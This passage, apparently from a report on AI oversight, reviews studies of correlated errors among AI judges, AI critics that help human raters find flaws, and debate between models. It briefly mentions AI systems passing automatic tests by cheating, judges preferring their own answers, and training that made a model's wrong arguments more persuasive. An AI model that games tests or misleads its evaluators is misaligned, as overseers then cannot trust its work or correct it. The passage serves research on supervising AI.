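Developers often let several AI judges vote, hoping that their errors will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about how two pieces of text relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39 on the main dataset. By the formula given earlier for raters who share working conditions, nine such judges provide about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such questions.

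Kohli estimates that ten human labels carried as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. This implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16 between people's errors, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 between the AI judges' errors. So the AI judges' errors look more alike than people's. But the test favours people, because it treats the majority's answer as the truth. A mistake that most people share would count as correct, and an AI judge that avoided it would be marked wrong.

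Better models don't solve the problem, because they can still make the same mistakes as each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose between two answers, one of which was known to be better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose correctly 92% of the time on average, compared with 66% for five small open models. But the correlation between the three models' errors was 0.56, compared with 0.20 for the small models. At a correlation of 0.56, if one of the three gets a question wrong, each of the others has about a 60% chance of getting it wrong too, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

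The three judges come from different companies, so a developer can't count on getting independent opinions by buying from several suppliers. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, which hardly changed the correlation on this dataset. They also trained three small models by reinforcement learning to see whether that made the models' errors more alike, and it didn't. The researchers could not identify the cause of the correlation.

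The judges share many of their remaining mistakes. Training on their judgements will reinforce those mistakes, and adding more judges of the same kind won't reveal them. Mixing strong and weak models added independent information, raising the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the majority vote of the three leading models alone (93.3%).

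### Helping people find errors

AI models can also assist raters instead of replacing them. A rater may take an hour to find a fault that she would recognise at once if someone pointed it out. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms.

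A later OpenAI experiment, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), did the same for computer code. The critic model caught more bugs than paid reviewers did, and on naturally occurring errors, people preferred its reviews to human ones 63% of the time. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

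Debate goes further by having two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that a false claim will be harder to defend when an opponent can expose it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people questions about stories that only the debaters could read. These judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive also made judges more accurate. In Wen and colleagues' disputed experiment, training made a model's wrong arguments more convincing, but the judges there heard only one side.

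*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested that difference with human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after hearing both sides, and 74% after questioning a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

Debate helped less in other experiments. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people written arguments and counterarguments about difficult passages, but this didn't make their answers more accurate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as the judges. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser throughout, but they did clearly better than judges answering alone only when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. Much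 of the benefit may therefore come from the debaters' quotations.

These models are old. Newer ones are better both at finding faults and at making a weak case sound good, so they could mislead raters either more or less than the older ones did. The form of the help also matters, because a criticism gives a rater something specific to check, whereas a suggested verdict can be copied, as Schroeder and colleagues' annotators often did. And if a critic has the same blind spot as the answering model, it won't mention the fault.

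### What each method can cover

| Method | Errors it removes | Errors it adds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Raters' reactions to tone, length and confidence | Faulty tests, and passes obtained by cheating | Advice and other work that no program can check |
| AI judges | Differences between raters, and some lapses of attention | Mistakes that models share, and a preference for their own answers | Questions that leading models get wrong together, or whose principles people dispute |
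| Assisted raters | Faults that people lack the time or knowledge to find | Imaginary faults, and undue trust in the assistant | Questions where neither the rater nor the assistant can get the evidence |

Developers can combine these methods. For the warfarin question, a program could check that the reply gives the correct dose. An AI judge could apply a principle that medical advice must mention serious risks, and could penalize agreement with false beliefs, much as Shapira and colleagues propose. A critic could tell the son that the reassuring reply ignores his mother's kidney disease.

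Combining these methods helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If the judge and the critic are both leading language models, they may well miss the same errors. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify the mistakes that judges share before relying on their votes. Engineers can produce such a set for programming, though OpenAI's audits show that this takes a lot of work. For medical advice, the set would need cases with known outcomes, but a few hundred might be enough to catch a common error.
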